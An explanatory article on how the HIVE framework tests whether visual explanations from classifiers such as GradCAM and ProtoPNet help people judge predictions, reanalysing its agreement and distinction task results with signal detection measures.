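# Testing whether explanations help people judge an image classifier: agreement tasks and distinction tasks

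## The decision being supported and why people must be tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. Suppose someone who is not a bird expert photographs a small brown sparrow and runs the picture through a classifier trained on birds. The program returns a species name, clay-coloured sparrow, and an explanation, such as a colour overlay on the bird's head or a few patches from other photographs that resemble parts of this one. The person cannot check the name against their own knowledge, because a Brewer's sparrow would look much the same to them. They must use the photograph, the species name and the explanation to decide whether to rely on the prediction.

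Researchers have proposed many methods for producing such explanations, but fewer ways of testing whether they help a person in this position. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) developed *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), a framework for testing explanations in studies with people. The group, based at Princeton University, presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022. An explanation could help its user by exposing an error, for instance, or by making the model's workings easier to follow. Exposing errors is the easiest of these to test, because the researcher knows the true species and can count how often people get it right.

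### What the classifier outputs

The classifier computes a score for every class on its list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class *k* is exp(*s*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all classes, where *s* is a class's score. The classes are ranked by score, and the highest is the top prediction. For the sparrow photograph, clay-coloured sparrow might get a probability of 0.60 and Brewer's sparrow 0.25, with the remaining 0.15 spread over all the other birds on the list.

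The probability is useful, but users cannot decide from it alone, because a network can give a wrong label a high probability. The user study in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included a group of 50 test images that a standard network had mislabelled with a probability of 0.8 or more.

Kim and colleagues drew their photographs from two public image sets. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) covers 200 bird species, and ImageNet holds about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, from animals to household objects. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the four classifiers tested on CUB named the right species for between 74.2% and 81.7% of the test images, so a user who accepted every prediction would be wrong roughly one time in four or five. CUB is also better than ImageNet for testing explanations, because few people can name a sparrow's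 species unaided. Most people already recognise a typewriter, so a right answer about one may owe nothing to the explanation.

### How the four explanations work

HIVE covers four methods. GradCAM works on an already trained classifier and produces a heatmap, a colour overlay marking the regions that counted most for a class. BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are classifiers whose designers built the explanation into the calculation.

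GradCAM applies to convolutional networks, a common kind of image classifier, which pass a picture through a series of layers. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids (14 by 14 cells in one widely used network), and each grid records where in the picture some learned feature occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the score for one class and compute how much it would change if the value in each cell changed slightly. Averaging those changes over a grid gives that grid a weight. They then add the grids together using the weights, set any negative totals to zero, and stretch the result over the photograph. In symbols, with *y*ᶜ for the score of class *c*, *A*ᵏ for grid *k* and *Z* for the number of cells in a grid:

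$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap}^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The procedure needs no retraining and gives a separate heatmap for any class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "tiger cat" heatmap falls on the cat and the "boxer" heatmap on the dog. The heatmaps are coarse, though. Selvaraju and colleagues note that theirs locates the cat easily but leaves it unclear why the network predicted a tiger cat in particular. The difficulty is presumably worse with two species of sparrow, since the evidence for both lies on the same small bird.

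BagNet avoids the approximation by restricting what the classifier can use. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the network looks at each square of 33 by 33 pixels in isolation and gives it a value for every class. Those values form one heatmap per class. The network averages each heatmap to get the class score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities (Brendel and Bethge, 2019, *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*). The heatmap therefore shows exactly how much each square contributed to the score. However, the arrangement of the parts doesn't affect the score, so five loose wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

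A prototype explanation matches regions of the photograph to patches of training images that the model has learned as typical of a class. ProtoPNet, introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), learns ten such patches for each class, or 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB. It measures the distance *d* between each prototype and every region of a new photograph, using the network's internal representation of the image. It converts the distance into a similarity score, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, so that a close match scores high. Each prototype keeps only the score of its best-matching region. In the paper's example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The model multiplies all the similarity scores by learned weights, adds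 them up for each class, and converts the totals into probabilities.

ProtoTree arranges its prototypes as a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. At each fork, the model compares one prototype with the photograph. If the best match is close enough, the prototype counts as present and the image takes one branch; otherwise it takes the other. The branch where the path ends determines the species. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) illustrate this in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* with a scarlet tanager, which the tree identifies by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. Classifying a bird takes about eight decisions on average, whereas ProtoPNet adds up 2,000 comparisons. The full displays are still hard for a newcomer to follow, and Kim and colleagues simplified both prototype methods before showing them to anyone.

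Chen and colleagues consider built-in explanations better because, they argue, a heatmap added afterwards does not explain how the network actually reached its decision. This is a fair point about accuracy, but it is much less clear that built-in explanations are more useful. Brendel and Bethge observe that two images can be close together in a network's internal representation without any similarity a person would recognise, so a ProtoPNet display could match the calculation exactly and still baffle the birdwatcher. A BagNet heatmap accounts exactly for the score of one class, but the user also needs to know why that class scored higher than the runner-up, whose heatmap may look almost the same.

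### What automatic scores measure

Testing people takes time, and most researchers have scored heatmaps by computer instead. Two common scores compare the heatmap with an outline or box that annotators drew around the object.

The pointing game counts a heatmap as a hit if its hottest point lies on the object and as a miss otherwise. The score is the percentage of hits. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, devised the game to compare how well different methods pick out a named object in a crowded scene. They acknowledged that the game ignores whether the classifier is right and is trivial when one large object fills the image. On one standard set of photographs, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5%.

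Intersection-over-union (IoU) measures how closely the heatmap's hot region, the part above some threshold, matches the object. It is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. If a bird covers 600 pixels, the hot region covers 400, and they share 300, the IoU is 300/700, or about 0.43.

Both scores are based on the assumption that a good explanation of the label "sparrow" should highlight the sparrow. Kim and colleagues computed them for GradCAM heatmaps on the whole CUB test set, separating the photographs the classifier got right from those it got wrong. For each photograph, they scored the heatmaps for the predicted species and for certain other species.

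| Classifier's prediction | Heatmap drawn for | Pointing game | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Predicted (true) species | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Right | Second-ranked species | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Predicted (wrong) species | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Wrong | True species | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Wrong | Second-ranked species | 0.80 | 0.26 |

When the classifier names the wrong species, the heatmap for that species still hits the bird 83% of the time. This is expected because a network that confuses two sparrows has usually based its answer on the sparrow. On the same photographs, the heatmap for the true species hits the bird only 73% of the time. Someone who used only the pointing game to choose between the two heatmaps would choose the wrong species more often than the right one.

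The scores do give a little information about whether a prediction is correct. Heatmaps for correct predictions localise better on average than heatmaps for wrong ones, with scores of 0.92 against 0.83 in the pointing game and 0.38 against 0.29 in IoU. But IoU varies between photographs with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a gap of 0.09 does little to help the user judge the single prediction in front of them. When the classifier errs on ImageNet, the heatmap for the true class scores higher than the heatmap for the wrong class (0.91 against 0.82, using whichever annotated box fits best), but the wrong-class heatmap still lands on the object more than four times in five.

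### Whether the scores track people's answers

A localisation score could still be useful if it predicted how people respond. Kim and colleagues tested this on the GradCAM heatmaps their participants had seen. When participants rated their confidence in a single prediction, the correlation between their confidence and the heatmap's localisation quality was close to zero. When they chose among four predictions, their choices had no meaningful relationship to the scores either. The supplementary material suggests that this second result may arise because all four heatmaps localise about equally well. If so, the result is weaker evidence about people, because scores that barely vary could not predict participants' choices even if participants cared which regions were highlighted. But scores that are nearly equal for four rival explanations also cannot show which of them would help.

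Nguyen and colleagues had already found something similar in a separate study, in which people saw one label at a time and decided whether it was right. They took the heatmaps for 150 photographs from ImageNet and 150 from a set of dog breeds, and correlated three localisation scores, including the pointing game and IoU, with the accuracy of people's decisions. The highest correlation was 0.22, for GradCAM and IoU on ImageNet. For GradCAM on the dogs, and for a second heatmap method on both sets, the values lay between −0.12 and 0.07. They used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, because the annotators' boxes mark the true object and so can't be used to score a wrong label's heatmap. On such photographs, the accurate decision is always to accept the label. The correlations therefore show only how localisation relates to people's acceptance of correct labels. They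 don't show whether better-placed heatmaps help people catch wrong ones. On that question, Nguyen and colleagues offer only the observation that heatmaps often mark the main object whether or not the classifier is right.

Rewarding heatmaps for landing on the object is also a problem because the network may have relied on something else. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a highlighted object tempts people to conclude that the network used the object as they would, when it may have used quite different features. Brendel and Bethge found that their model, BagNet, often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the training photographs hold the fish up. A heatmap that correctly marked the fingers would count as a miss against an outline of the fish, even though it might be just what a user needed in order to distrust the prediction.

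Some automatic scores are computed without annotated outlines, by deleting the highlighted regions and measuring the effect on the model's output. This comes closer to testing whether the heatmap accurately reflects the model. But Kim and colleagues object that such scores do not capture how useful people find a heatmap when making a decision, and that they do not apply to other forms of explanation, such as a ProtoTree path.

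### From two requirements to two tasks

Asking people for their opinion of an explanation is not enough either. Early studies often asked participants which explanation seemed more reasonable or which model they would trust. In HIVE, participants rated their understanding of the method they had used at an average of 3.8 after finishing the task, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average dropped to 3.5 after they saw their results, and several said they had expected to do better.

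Kim and colleagues wanted a test that an explanation could fail. They also wanted to use the same test for heatmaps and prototypes, so that they could compare methods with very different outputs. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. On the HIVE project page, they say that any explanation meant to assist a decision should be understandable to people and should let them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

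They designed one task for each requirement. In the agreement task, meant to test understanding, participants see one prediction with its explanation and rate how confident they are that the prediction is correct or incorrect. In the distinction task, meant to test whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones, participants see several candidate predictions for one image, each with its own explanation, and pick the correct one. The conference paper uses the agreement task somewhat differently, to measure how readily people believe a prediction once it comes with an explanation, and treats the distinction task as the main test.

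## Running and scoring an agreement task

Participants in an agreement task see a photograph, a single prediction and the explanation for it, much as the birdwatcher did. The main difference is that Kim and colleagues hid the class names. In the ProtoPNet study, for example, the prediction appeared as "Species 2", so participants could not look the bird up or use anything they already knew about sparrows.

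### The procedure

Each session ran in this order:

1. Participants read about the study, gave their consent, and reported how much they knew about machine learning.
2. They read a description of the explanation method in everyday words. Kim and colleagues wrote "photo" for "image" and "previously-seen photos" for "training set". Participants could reopen the description at any time.
3. They saw a preview of the task, with example explanations for one correct and one incorrect prediction, and rated how well they understood the method.
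4. They judged ten photographs, each with one prediction and its explanation. Five of the predictions were correct and five were incorrect, in random order.
5. They rated their understanding again, learned their score, and rated it once more. They then stated how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it instead.

For each photograph, participants chose one of four answers, numbered 1 to 4 in the supplementary material for *HIVE*: confident that the prediction is incorrect, somewhat confident that it is incorrect, somewhat confident that it is correct, and confident that it is correct. There was no middle option, so participants had to judge each prediction either correct or incorrect.

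Half of the predictions shown to participants are wrong, although the classifiers were wrong on only 18% to 33% of images in ordinary testing. The even split gives the researcher as many answers about wrong predictions as about right ones, and a participant who accepts every prediction scores exactly 50%. However, participants see errors more often than a real user would.

The way the researcher draws the heatmaps also matters. Kim and colleagues rescaled each one separately for this task, so a heatmap based on weak evidence could look as vivid as one based on strong evidence. This arguably puts BagNet at a disadvantage, because the strength of its colours would otherwise show how strong the evidence for the class was. Participants in the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree studies saw prototypes instead of heatmaps. They had to look closely at the explanation, because they rated how similar each prototype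 was to the matching part of the photograph before they judged the prediction.

The question should be about the prediction, because the researcher can't mark an opinion about the explanation right or wrong. A birdwatcher might find it sensible that a heatmap marks the bird's head and still doubt the predicted species. Kim and colleagues asked ProtoPNet participants what they thought about the model's prediction, but their project page describes the task as asking whether people agree with the explanation.

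### From answers to acceptance rates

The researcher counts answers 3 and 4 as accepting the prediction and answers 1 and 2 as rejecting it, then calculates the acceptance rate, the share of predictions that participants accept, separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Each rate in HIVE comes from 250 answers, because 50 participants each judged five predictions of each kind. In the GradCAM study on birds, participants accepted 181 of 250 correct predictions (72.4%) and 168 of 250 incorrect ones (67.2%).

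Kim and colleagues publish accuracy rather than acceptance rates. For correct predictions, the two are the same. For incorrect predictions, accuracy is the share that participants reject, so the acceptance rate is 100% minus accuracy. GradCAM's published accuracy of 32.8% therefore gives an acceptance rate of 67.2%. The table below makes this conversion for all six studies, and its last column is the average of the two accuracies.

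| Images | Method | Correct predictions accepted | Incorrect predictions accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| CUB | BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 59.0% |
| CUB | ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| CUB | ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 51.6% |
| ImageNet | GradCAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 50.8% |

Averaged over the six studies, participants accepted about 60% of the incorrect predictions and 71% of the correct ones. With a perfect explanation, they would accept none of the incorrect predictions and all of the correct ones. With an uninformative explanation, the two rates would be about equal, whether high or low. The gap between the rates is therefore the first thing to check. It ranges from 1.6 percentage points for BagNet on ImageNet to 19.6 for ProtoPNet.

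The results don't support a simple ranking of the methods. BagNet has one of the larger gaps on birds and the smallest on ImageNet, while GradCAM does better on ImageNet than on birds. With 50 people per study, some of these differences may be noise. For ProtoTree, the paper's text gives an overall accuracy of 53.6%, but the two rates in its table average 51.6%. Kim and colleagues also ran a second version of the ProtoTree study, in which participants picked the first step of the tree they disagreed with, and accuracy was 52.8%. The researchers could not conclude that participants beat chance in either version.

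Reducing four answers to two loses some information. Kim and colleagues also report the average rating, on a scale with a midpoint of 2.5. For GradCAM on birds, the average was 2.9 for correct predictions and 2.8 for incorrect ones. For ProtoPNet, the averages were 3.0 and 2.4. ProtoPNet participants accepted slightly more than half of the incorrect predictions, but their average rating for these leaned towards rejection, so they must have been firmer when they rejected an incorrect prediction than when they accepted one. The acceptance rates alone therefore make ProtoPNet look slightly worse than it was.

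Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell most in the GradCAM study on ImageNet, from 3.9 after the task to 3.0 once they saw their scores.

### Adding example images

Without a class name, GradCAM and BagNet participants don't know what the predicted species looks like. They can see that the heatmap covers the bird's head, but they can't check whether the head is the right shape or colour. ProtoPNet avoids this problem because each prototype in its explanation comes from a photograph of the predicted species. ProtoTree participants also see patches from training photographs, though not necessarily of that species.

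Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the heatmap studies that also showed three example images from the predicted class. Overall accuracy, averaged over birds and ImageNet, rose by 5.3 percentage points for GradCAM and 7.1 for BagNet.

| Images | Method | Correct predictions accepted, without → with examples | Incorrect predictions accepted, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
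| CUB | GradCAM | 72.4% → 83.2% | 67.2% → 63.2% |
| CUB | BagNet | 75.6% → 83.6% | 57.6% → 55.6% |
| ImageNet | GradCAM | 70.8% → 78.4% | 55.2% → 56.4% |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 66.0% → 77.2% | 64.4% → 57.2% |

Most of the improvement came from participants accepting more correct predictions. Acceptance of incorrect predictions fell by only 2 to 7 points in three of the studies and rose slightly in the fourth. The example images therefore help much less with catching errors than the overall gains suggest. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a good classifier's wrong predictions are often convincing. If the classifier has confused two similar sparrows, three photographs of the wrong sparrow will look a lot like the bird being classified.

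It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the heatmaps. Participants could have ignored the heatmap and compared the photograph with the three examples. To find out, a researcher would need another group that saw the examples without the heatmap.

### Separating sensitivity from leaning

A participant may accept many wrong predictions because they can't tell correct predictions from wrong ones, or because they tend to say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, provides a separate measure for each. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to spot faulty outputs from AI systems.

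Signal detection theory assumes that each prediction gives the participant some degree of conviction that it is right. Correct predictions produce more conviction on average, but the distributions for correct and incorrect predictions overlap. The participant accepts a prediction when their conviction exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions' means, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between those means to the threshold. A d′ of zero means the participant cannot tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, and a negative *c* means they lean towards saying yes (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

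Let *H* be the acceptance rate for correct predictions and *F* the rate for incorrect ones. The function *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The standard estimates, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

For GradCAM on birds, *z*(0.724) is 0.595 and *z*(0.672) is 0.445. Their difference, d′, is 0.15, and minus half their sum, *c*, is −0.52. Kim and colleagues report neither measure, so the values below are calculated from their published rates.

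| Images | Method | d′ | *c* | d′ with examples | *c* with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | GradCAM | 0.15 | −0.52 | 0.62 | −0.65 |
| CUB | BagNet | 0.50 | −0.44 | 0.84 | −0.56 |
| CUB | ProtoPNet | 0.53 | −0.35 | – | – |
| CUB | ProtoTree | 0.09 | −0.37 | – | – |
| ImageNet | GradCAM | 0.42 | −0.34 | 0.62 | −0.47 |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 0.04 | −0.39 | 0.56 | −0.46 |

These sensitivities are low. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of an observer with a d′ of 2 and a *c* of −0.50, which is almost the same *c* as GradCAM's. That observer says yes to 93% of the true cases and 31% of the false ones, compared with 72% and 67% for the GradCAM participants. d′ can also be converted into how often a person shown one correct and one incorrect prediction would choose the correct one as more convincing. For someone with ProtoPNet's d′ of 0.53, this would be about 65% of the time if the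 theory's assumptions hold.

The main problem is that participants could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones. HIVE gives most of its attention to their leaning towards yes, which has little effect on these scores. With the same sensitivity but no leaning, accuracy would have risen from 52.6% to 53.0% for GradCAM and from 59.8% to 60.4% for ProtoPNet. The gain would have been less than one percentage point in all six studies, because participants would have accepted fewer wrong predictions but also rejected more right ones.

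Conditions with the same overall accuracy can also differ in d′ and *c*. With example images, GradCAM on birds and BagNet on ImageNet both had an accuracy of exactly 60%, but the GradCAM participants were more inclined to accept and had slightly higher sensitivity.

In all four comparisons, the example images made *c* more negative, even though acceptance of wrong predictions fell in three of them. Correct predictions became more convincing, which moved the midpoint between the two distributions upwards. Participants did not raise their threshold to match, so it ended up further below the midpoint. Because *c* can become more negative without people becoming more gullible, it is a good idea to publish the two acceptance rates alongside it.

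### How far to trust the derived values

Calculating d′ from rates averaged across participants can make people look less sensitive than they are. Suppose two participants each have a d′ of 1, but one leans towards accepting (*c* = −1) and the other towards rejecting (*c* = +1). The first accepts 93% of correct predictions and 69% of incorrect ones, and the second accepts 31% and 7%. Their average rates are 62% and 38%, which give a d′ of 0.62.

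How much this matters depends on how much participants differed. With five answers per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 20 to 22 percentage points if everyone had the same underlying rate. The GradCAM figures on birds (21.5 and 24.3) are close to that. The figures are higher for ProtoPNet's incorrect predictions (35.9) and for ProtoTree (about 34 in both cases), so participants in those studies probably differed in how readily they accepted predictions. The values for the two prototype methods may therefore be too low.

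It is better to calculate d′ for each person and then average, but this is difficult with only five answers of each kind. Someone who accepts all five correct predictions has an acceptance rate of 1, for which *z* is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates. Five out of five then becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92. The highest possible d′ is then 2.77, and the first wrong answer lowers it by 0.71, so the individual values would be very rough.

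The formulas also assume that the two distributions are normal and have the same spread. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, researchers can test this assumption with ratings but not with yes-or-no answers. With a four-point scale, a researcher can count only answer 4 as acceptance, answers 3 and 4, or every answer except 1. Each threshold gives a pair of acceptance rates. Plotting the pairs produces a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity without depending on any single threshold. An area of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. HIVE's participants gave four-point ratings, so a researcher could do this analysis with their individual answers, but not with the published averages alone.

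### What "confirmation bias" means here

Kim and colleagues describe the high acceptance of wrong predictions as confirmation bias, meaning a tendency to believe a prediction is correct when it comes with an explanation, even if the prediction is wrong. Kim uses the same term in her doctoral dissertation, *Advancing Responsible AI with Human-Centered Evaluation* (2025). In psychology, the term usually refers more narrowly to seeking out or interpreting evidence in a way that favours a belief one already holds.

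HIVE's participants may not have held any belief to confirm, since they had never seen the photograph before and did not know the names of the classes. The screen could plausibly have supplied one, because it showed a prediction and then only evidence for it. Participants may have started by assuming the prediction was right and then looked for ways the explanation fit. The task doesn't test this, because nobody recorded what participants believed before they saw the explanation.

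At least three other causes would produce the same acceptance rates. One is automation bias, in which participants accept the prediction because a computer made it. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that the European Union's AI Act treats this bias as overtrust in AI outputs. Another is acquiescence, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with whatever is put to them. The screen layout may have encouraged this, since the two "correct" answers came first in the list. Participants may also have reasonably expected the classifier to be right most of the time.

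The agreement task can separate any of these from poor discrimination, because they affect *c* but not d′. They all make *c* negative, so the task can't tell them apart. ProtoPNet participants gave the prototypes an average similarity of 2.9 out of 4 when they accepted a prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it, so they probably weren't acquiescing without looking.

Users' tendency to accept predictions is more reasonable than the label "confirmation bias" implies. The ProtoPNet classifier names the right species for 79.9% of test images, so before a user looks at the explanation, the odds that a prediction is right are about four to one. Rejecting a prediction makes sense only if explanations like the one shown are at least four times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones. For a user with a d′ of 0.53, only about 1% of wrong predictions would meet that threshold, so it makes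 sense to accept nearly all predictions. A user who accepted every prediction would be right about 80% of the time, whereas one who accepted and rejected at the rates in the ProtoPNet study would be right about 68% of the time.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reach the same conclusion from a general model of people taking advice from AI. They find that a leaning towards acceptance improves the final decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person. In HIVE, the leaning was weaker than the classifiers' accuracy would justify. The average acceptance rate was below the classifier's real accuracy in all six studies, by 1.5 percentage points for BagNet on ImageNet and by 17.3 for ProtoTree.

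None of this shows that participants were reasoning about accuracy. Kim and colleagues do not mention telling them how accurate the classifier was or how many of the ten predictions were wrong. If anything, seeing one correct and one incorrect example beforehand might have suggested an even split, in which case leaning towards acceptance would be a mistake, though a minor one.

A researcher could separate these accounts by changing one thing at a time. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports such an experiment on language models judging whether texts were written by AI. The experimenters reversed the order of the two answers, and separately told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Both changes should shift the criterion and leave sensitivity unchanged. The same design would suit people judging a classifier. If participants accepted more predictions when told that a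 larger share were correct, their expectations would be at least part of the cause. If acceptance changed when the "incorrect" answers came first, the layout would also be a cause. To test for acquiescence more directly, the researcher could ask half the participants whether the prediction is wrong. To test for automation bias, they could attribute the same predictions and explanations to a human expert.

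Measuring confirmation bias in the psychological sense requires a record of what people believed beforehand. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. When a person's first judgment conflicted with the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it was correct and 20% where it was incorrect. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43, similar to the better results in HIVE, but a *c* of about +0.63. The figures are not directly comparable, because they cover only cases of disagreement and most of the tasks did not involve explanations of images. Still, people leaned towards rejecting the AI's answer, the opposite of the lean in HIVE. They tended to keep their first judgment, which is much closer to what psychologists call confirmation bias than anything the agreement task measures.

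HIVE also defines the leaning towards acceptance as an effect of the explanation, but the studies cannot establish this because none included a group that saw predictions without explanations. Berger and colleagues did compare advice with and without explanations, using 16 versions of explained advice from four of their data sets. They found no clear overall pattern in how explanations changed either sensitivity or the leaning.

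## Running and scoring a distinction task

In a distinction task, participants see four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and pick the one they think is correct. They can't accept every prediction, as they could in an agreement task. Because all four predictions have explanations, a tendency to believe any explained prediction doesn't favour one option over another. Kim and colleagues made the distinction task their main test partly for this reason.

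### The procedure

The session is the same as in an agreement study except for the middle part. In the GradCAM and BagNet studies, each participant again judged ten photographs, five that the classifier had got right and five it had got wrong. Each photograph came with four heatmaps in random order, one for each candidate class. Participants said which class they thought was correct and which they thought the model had predicted. HIVE scores the second answer separately, as the output-prediction task.

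Prototype explanations take longer to read, so Kim and colleagues shortened those studies. ProtoPNet participants judged four photographs, each with four sets of prototypes. ProtoTree participants judged ten photographs but made only the last two decisions in the tree, which lead to four possible species. The classifier had correctly classified every photograph in both studies. HIVE therefore provides no evidence on whether prototypes help people find the right species when the classifier is wrong, which is when they most need help.

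The task is cheap to run. The GradCAM study cost $70 for 50 participants. Kim and colleagues have published the web pages for each version, along with scripts for posting them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They say most of the effort goes into designing the study and its screens.

### Choosing the four options

The four options always included the right answer. When the classifier was right, the options were its four highest-ranked classes. For the sparrow photograph, these would be clay-coloured sparrow, Brewer's sparrow and the next two birds on the list. When the classifier was wrong, the options were its top three classes plus the true one.

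A real user has no guarantee that the correct class is among the options. Suppose an app shows a birdwatcher its top four species, and the true species ranks ninth. The birdwatcher should then reject all four. HIVE's participants couldn't reject every option, and they never needed to because the correct class was always included. Their accuracy on the classifier's mistakes is therefore probably higher than a real user's would be.

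A researcher could leave the true class out of some sets and add a "none of these" option. This would be more realistic, but some participants would choose "none" more readily than others. As in the agreement task, the researcher would have to separate that tendency from participants' ability to tell the options apart.

The rule for wrong predictions gives four different classes only if the true class ranks fourth or lower. A classifier that confuses two sparrows will often rank the true species second. The researcher can leave such photographs out, which limits the study to the classifier's worse mistakes, or keep them and add another class, the obvious choice being the one ranked fourth. Anyone repeating the study should state which they did, since these near misses could be the hardest cases (the two heatmaps look alike) or the easiest (the true class has almost as much evidence as the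 predicted one).

Correctly predicted photographs also vary in difficulty. If the classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.60 and the next class 0.25, the heatmaps for both are based on substantial evidence. If it gives the top class 0.99, the heatmaps for the other three options may be based on very little evidence, and the right heatmap may be easier to identify.

### Hiding the class names

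As in the agreement task, Kim and colleagues hid the names of the candidate classes. If the four options for an ImageNet photograph of a typewriter were named, anyone could pick "typewriter" without looking at a heatmap. The researchers also hid the photograph's true class, because a real user wouldn't know it.

With the names hidden, a person who saw no explanations could only guess. Kim and colleagues therefore did not run a group without explanations and instead compared their results with 25%, the score expected from guessing. This benchmark depends on the number of options. In the user study in *ProDG* (2026), for example, participants chose which of two prototype explanations better matched an image, so guessing would give 50%.

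Hiding the names makes the task unlike ordinary use. A birdwatcher who sees the name "clay-coloured sparrow" can look the species up, compare it with a field guide, or rule it out because it doesn't live nearby. An explanation might be very useful, but only when combined with such knowledge, and researchers can't observe this if the names are hidden.

Heatmaps put participants at a greater disadvantage than prototypes do, as they did in the agreement task without example images. GradCAM participants saw the same bird image four times, with a different heatmap over it each time, and had no picture of any of the candidates. They could judge only where the colour fell, how tightly it clustered and how strong it was.

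### Scaling the four heatmaps together

The strength of the colour depends on a choice the researcher makes. In the agreement task, Kim and colleagues rescaled each heatmap separately. In the distinction task, they rescaled all four together. For GradCAM, they found the lowest value *m* and the highest value *M* anywhere in the four heatmaps, and converted each value *v* to:

$$v' = \frac{v - m}{M - m}$$

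Suppose one heatmap peaks at 8, another peaks at 4, and the lowest value in the set is 0. Scaling them together makes the peaks 1.0 and 0.5, so the first heatmap looks stronger. This difference would disappear if each heatmap were scaled separately, because both peaks would become 1.0.

The difference is worth keeping because it carries information about the classifier's scores. A BagNet class score is the average of that class's heatmap, so the heatmap with the highest average belongs to the predicted class. GradCAM heatmaps are similarly related to class scores in ResNet50, the network that Kim and colleagues used. To get a class score, ResNet50 averages each grid in its last convolutional layer, multiplies the averages by learned weights, and adds up the results plus a fixed amount for that class. If GradCAM did not set negative totals to zero, the values in its heatmap would add up to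 the class score minus that fixed amount.

Scaling the heatmaps together also lets participants pick the reddest one without considering which part of the bird it marks. The reddest heatmap usually belongs to the classifier's top class, so this strategy usually gives the right answer only when the classifier is right. Participants who use it are in effect trusting the classifier, so the task doesn't fully remove the tendency to believe its predictions.

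The heatmaps also show only relative strength. The highest value in each set always becomes 1, so four weak heatmaps can look as vivid as four strong ones. Participants can see which candidate has the most evidence, but they can't tell whether that evidence is strong.

### What participants chose

The table gives the share of answers that named the correct class (Kim and colleagues). Guessing would give 25% in every cell.

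| Images | Method | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | GradCAM | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| CUB | BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| CUB | ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested |
| CUB | ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet | GradCAM | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 38.4% | 26.0% |

Participants beat guessing with all four methods when the classifier was right, but did little better than guessing when it was wrong. Of the four results in the right-hand column, only BagNet on birds clearly exceeds 25% by the significance test that Kim and colleagues used. Averaging the two columns gives about 40% for the four heatmap studies, the figure in Kim and colleagues' introduction. That average obscures the most important result, that these heatmaps gave participants almost no help in correcting the classifier.

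Kim and colleagues suggest that explanations for correct predictions may be more coherent and convincing. That is possible, but choosing the reddest heatmap would produce the same pattern, and the GradCAM results on birds give some reason to suspect that some participants did this. Accuracy on correctly predicted photographs varied between participants with a standard deviation of 33.3 percentage points, well above the roughly 20 that chance alone would produce. So some participants must have done much better than others, or some sets of photographs must have been much easier. We would expect such variation if some people noticed that the reddest heatmap was usually right and others didn't.

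A researcher could easily test whether people relied on the strength of the colour by showing the same heatmaps to a new group, with each heatmap scaled separately. If accuracy on correctly predicted photographs fell from 71.2% to near 25%, the strength of the colour would account for nearly all of GradCAM's success. If accuracy stayed high, the location or shape of the highlighted region would have to be informative too.

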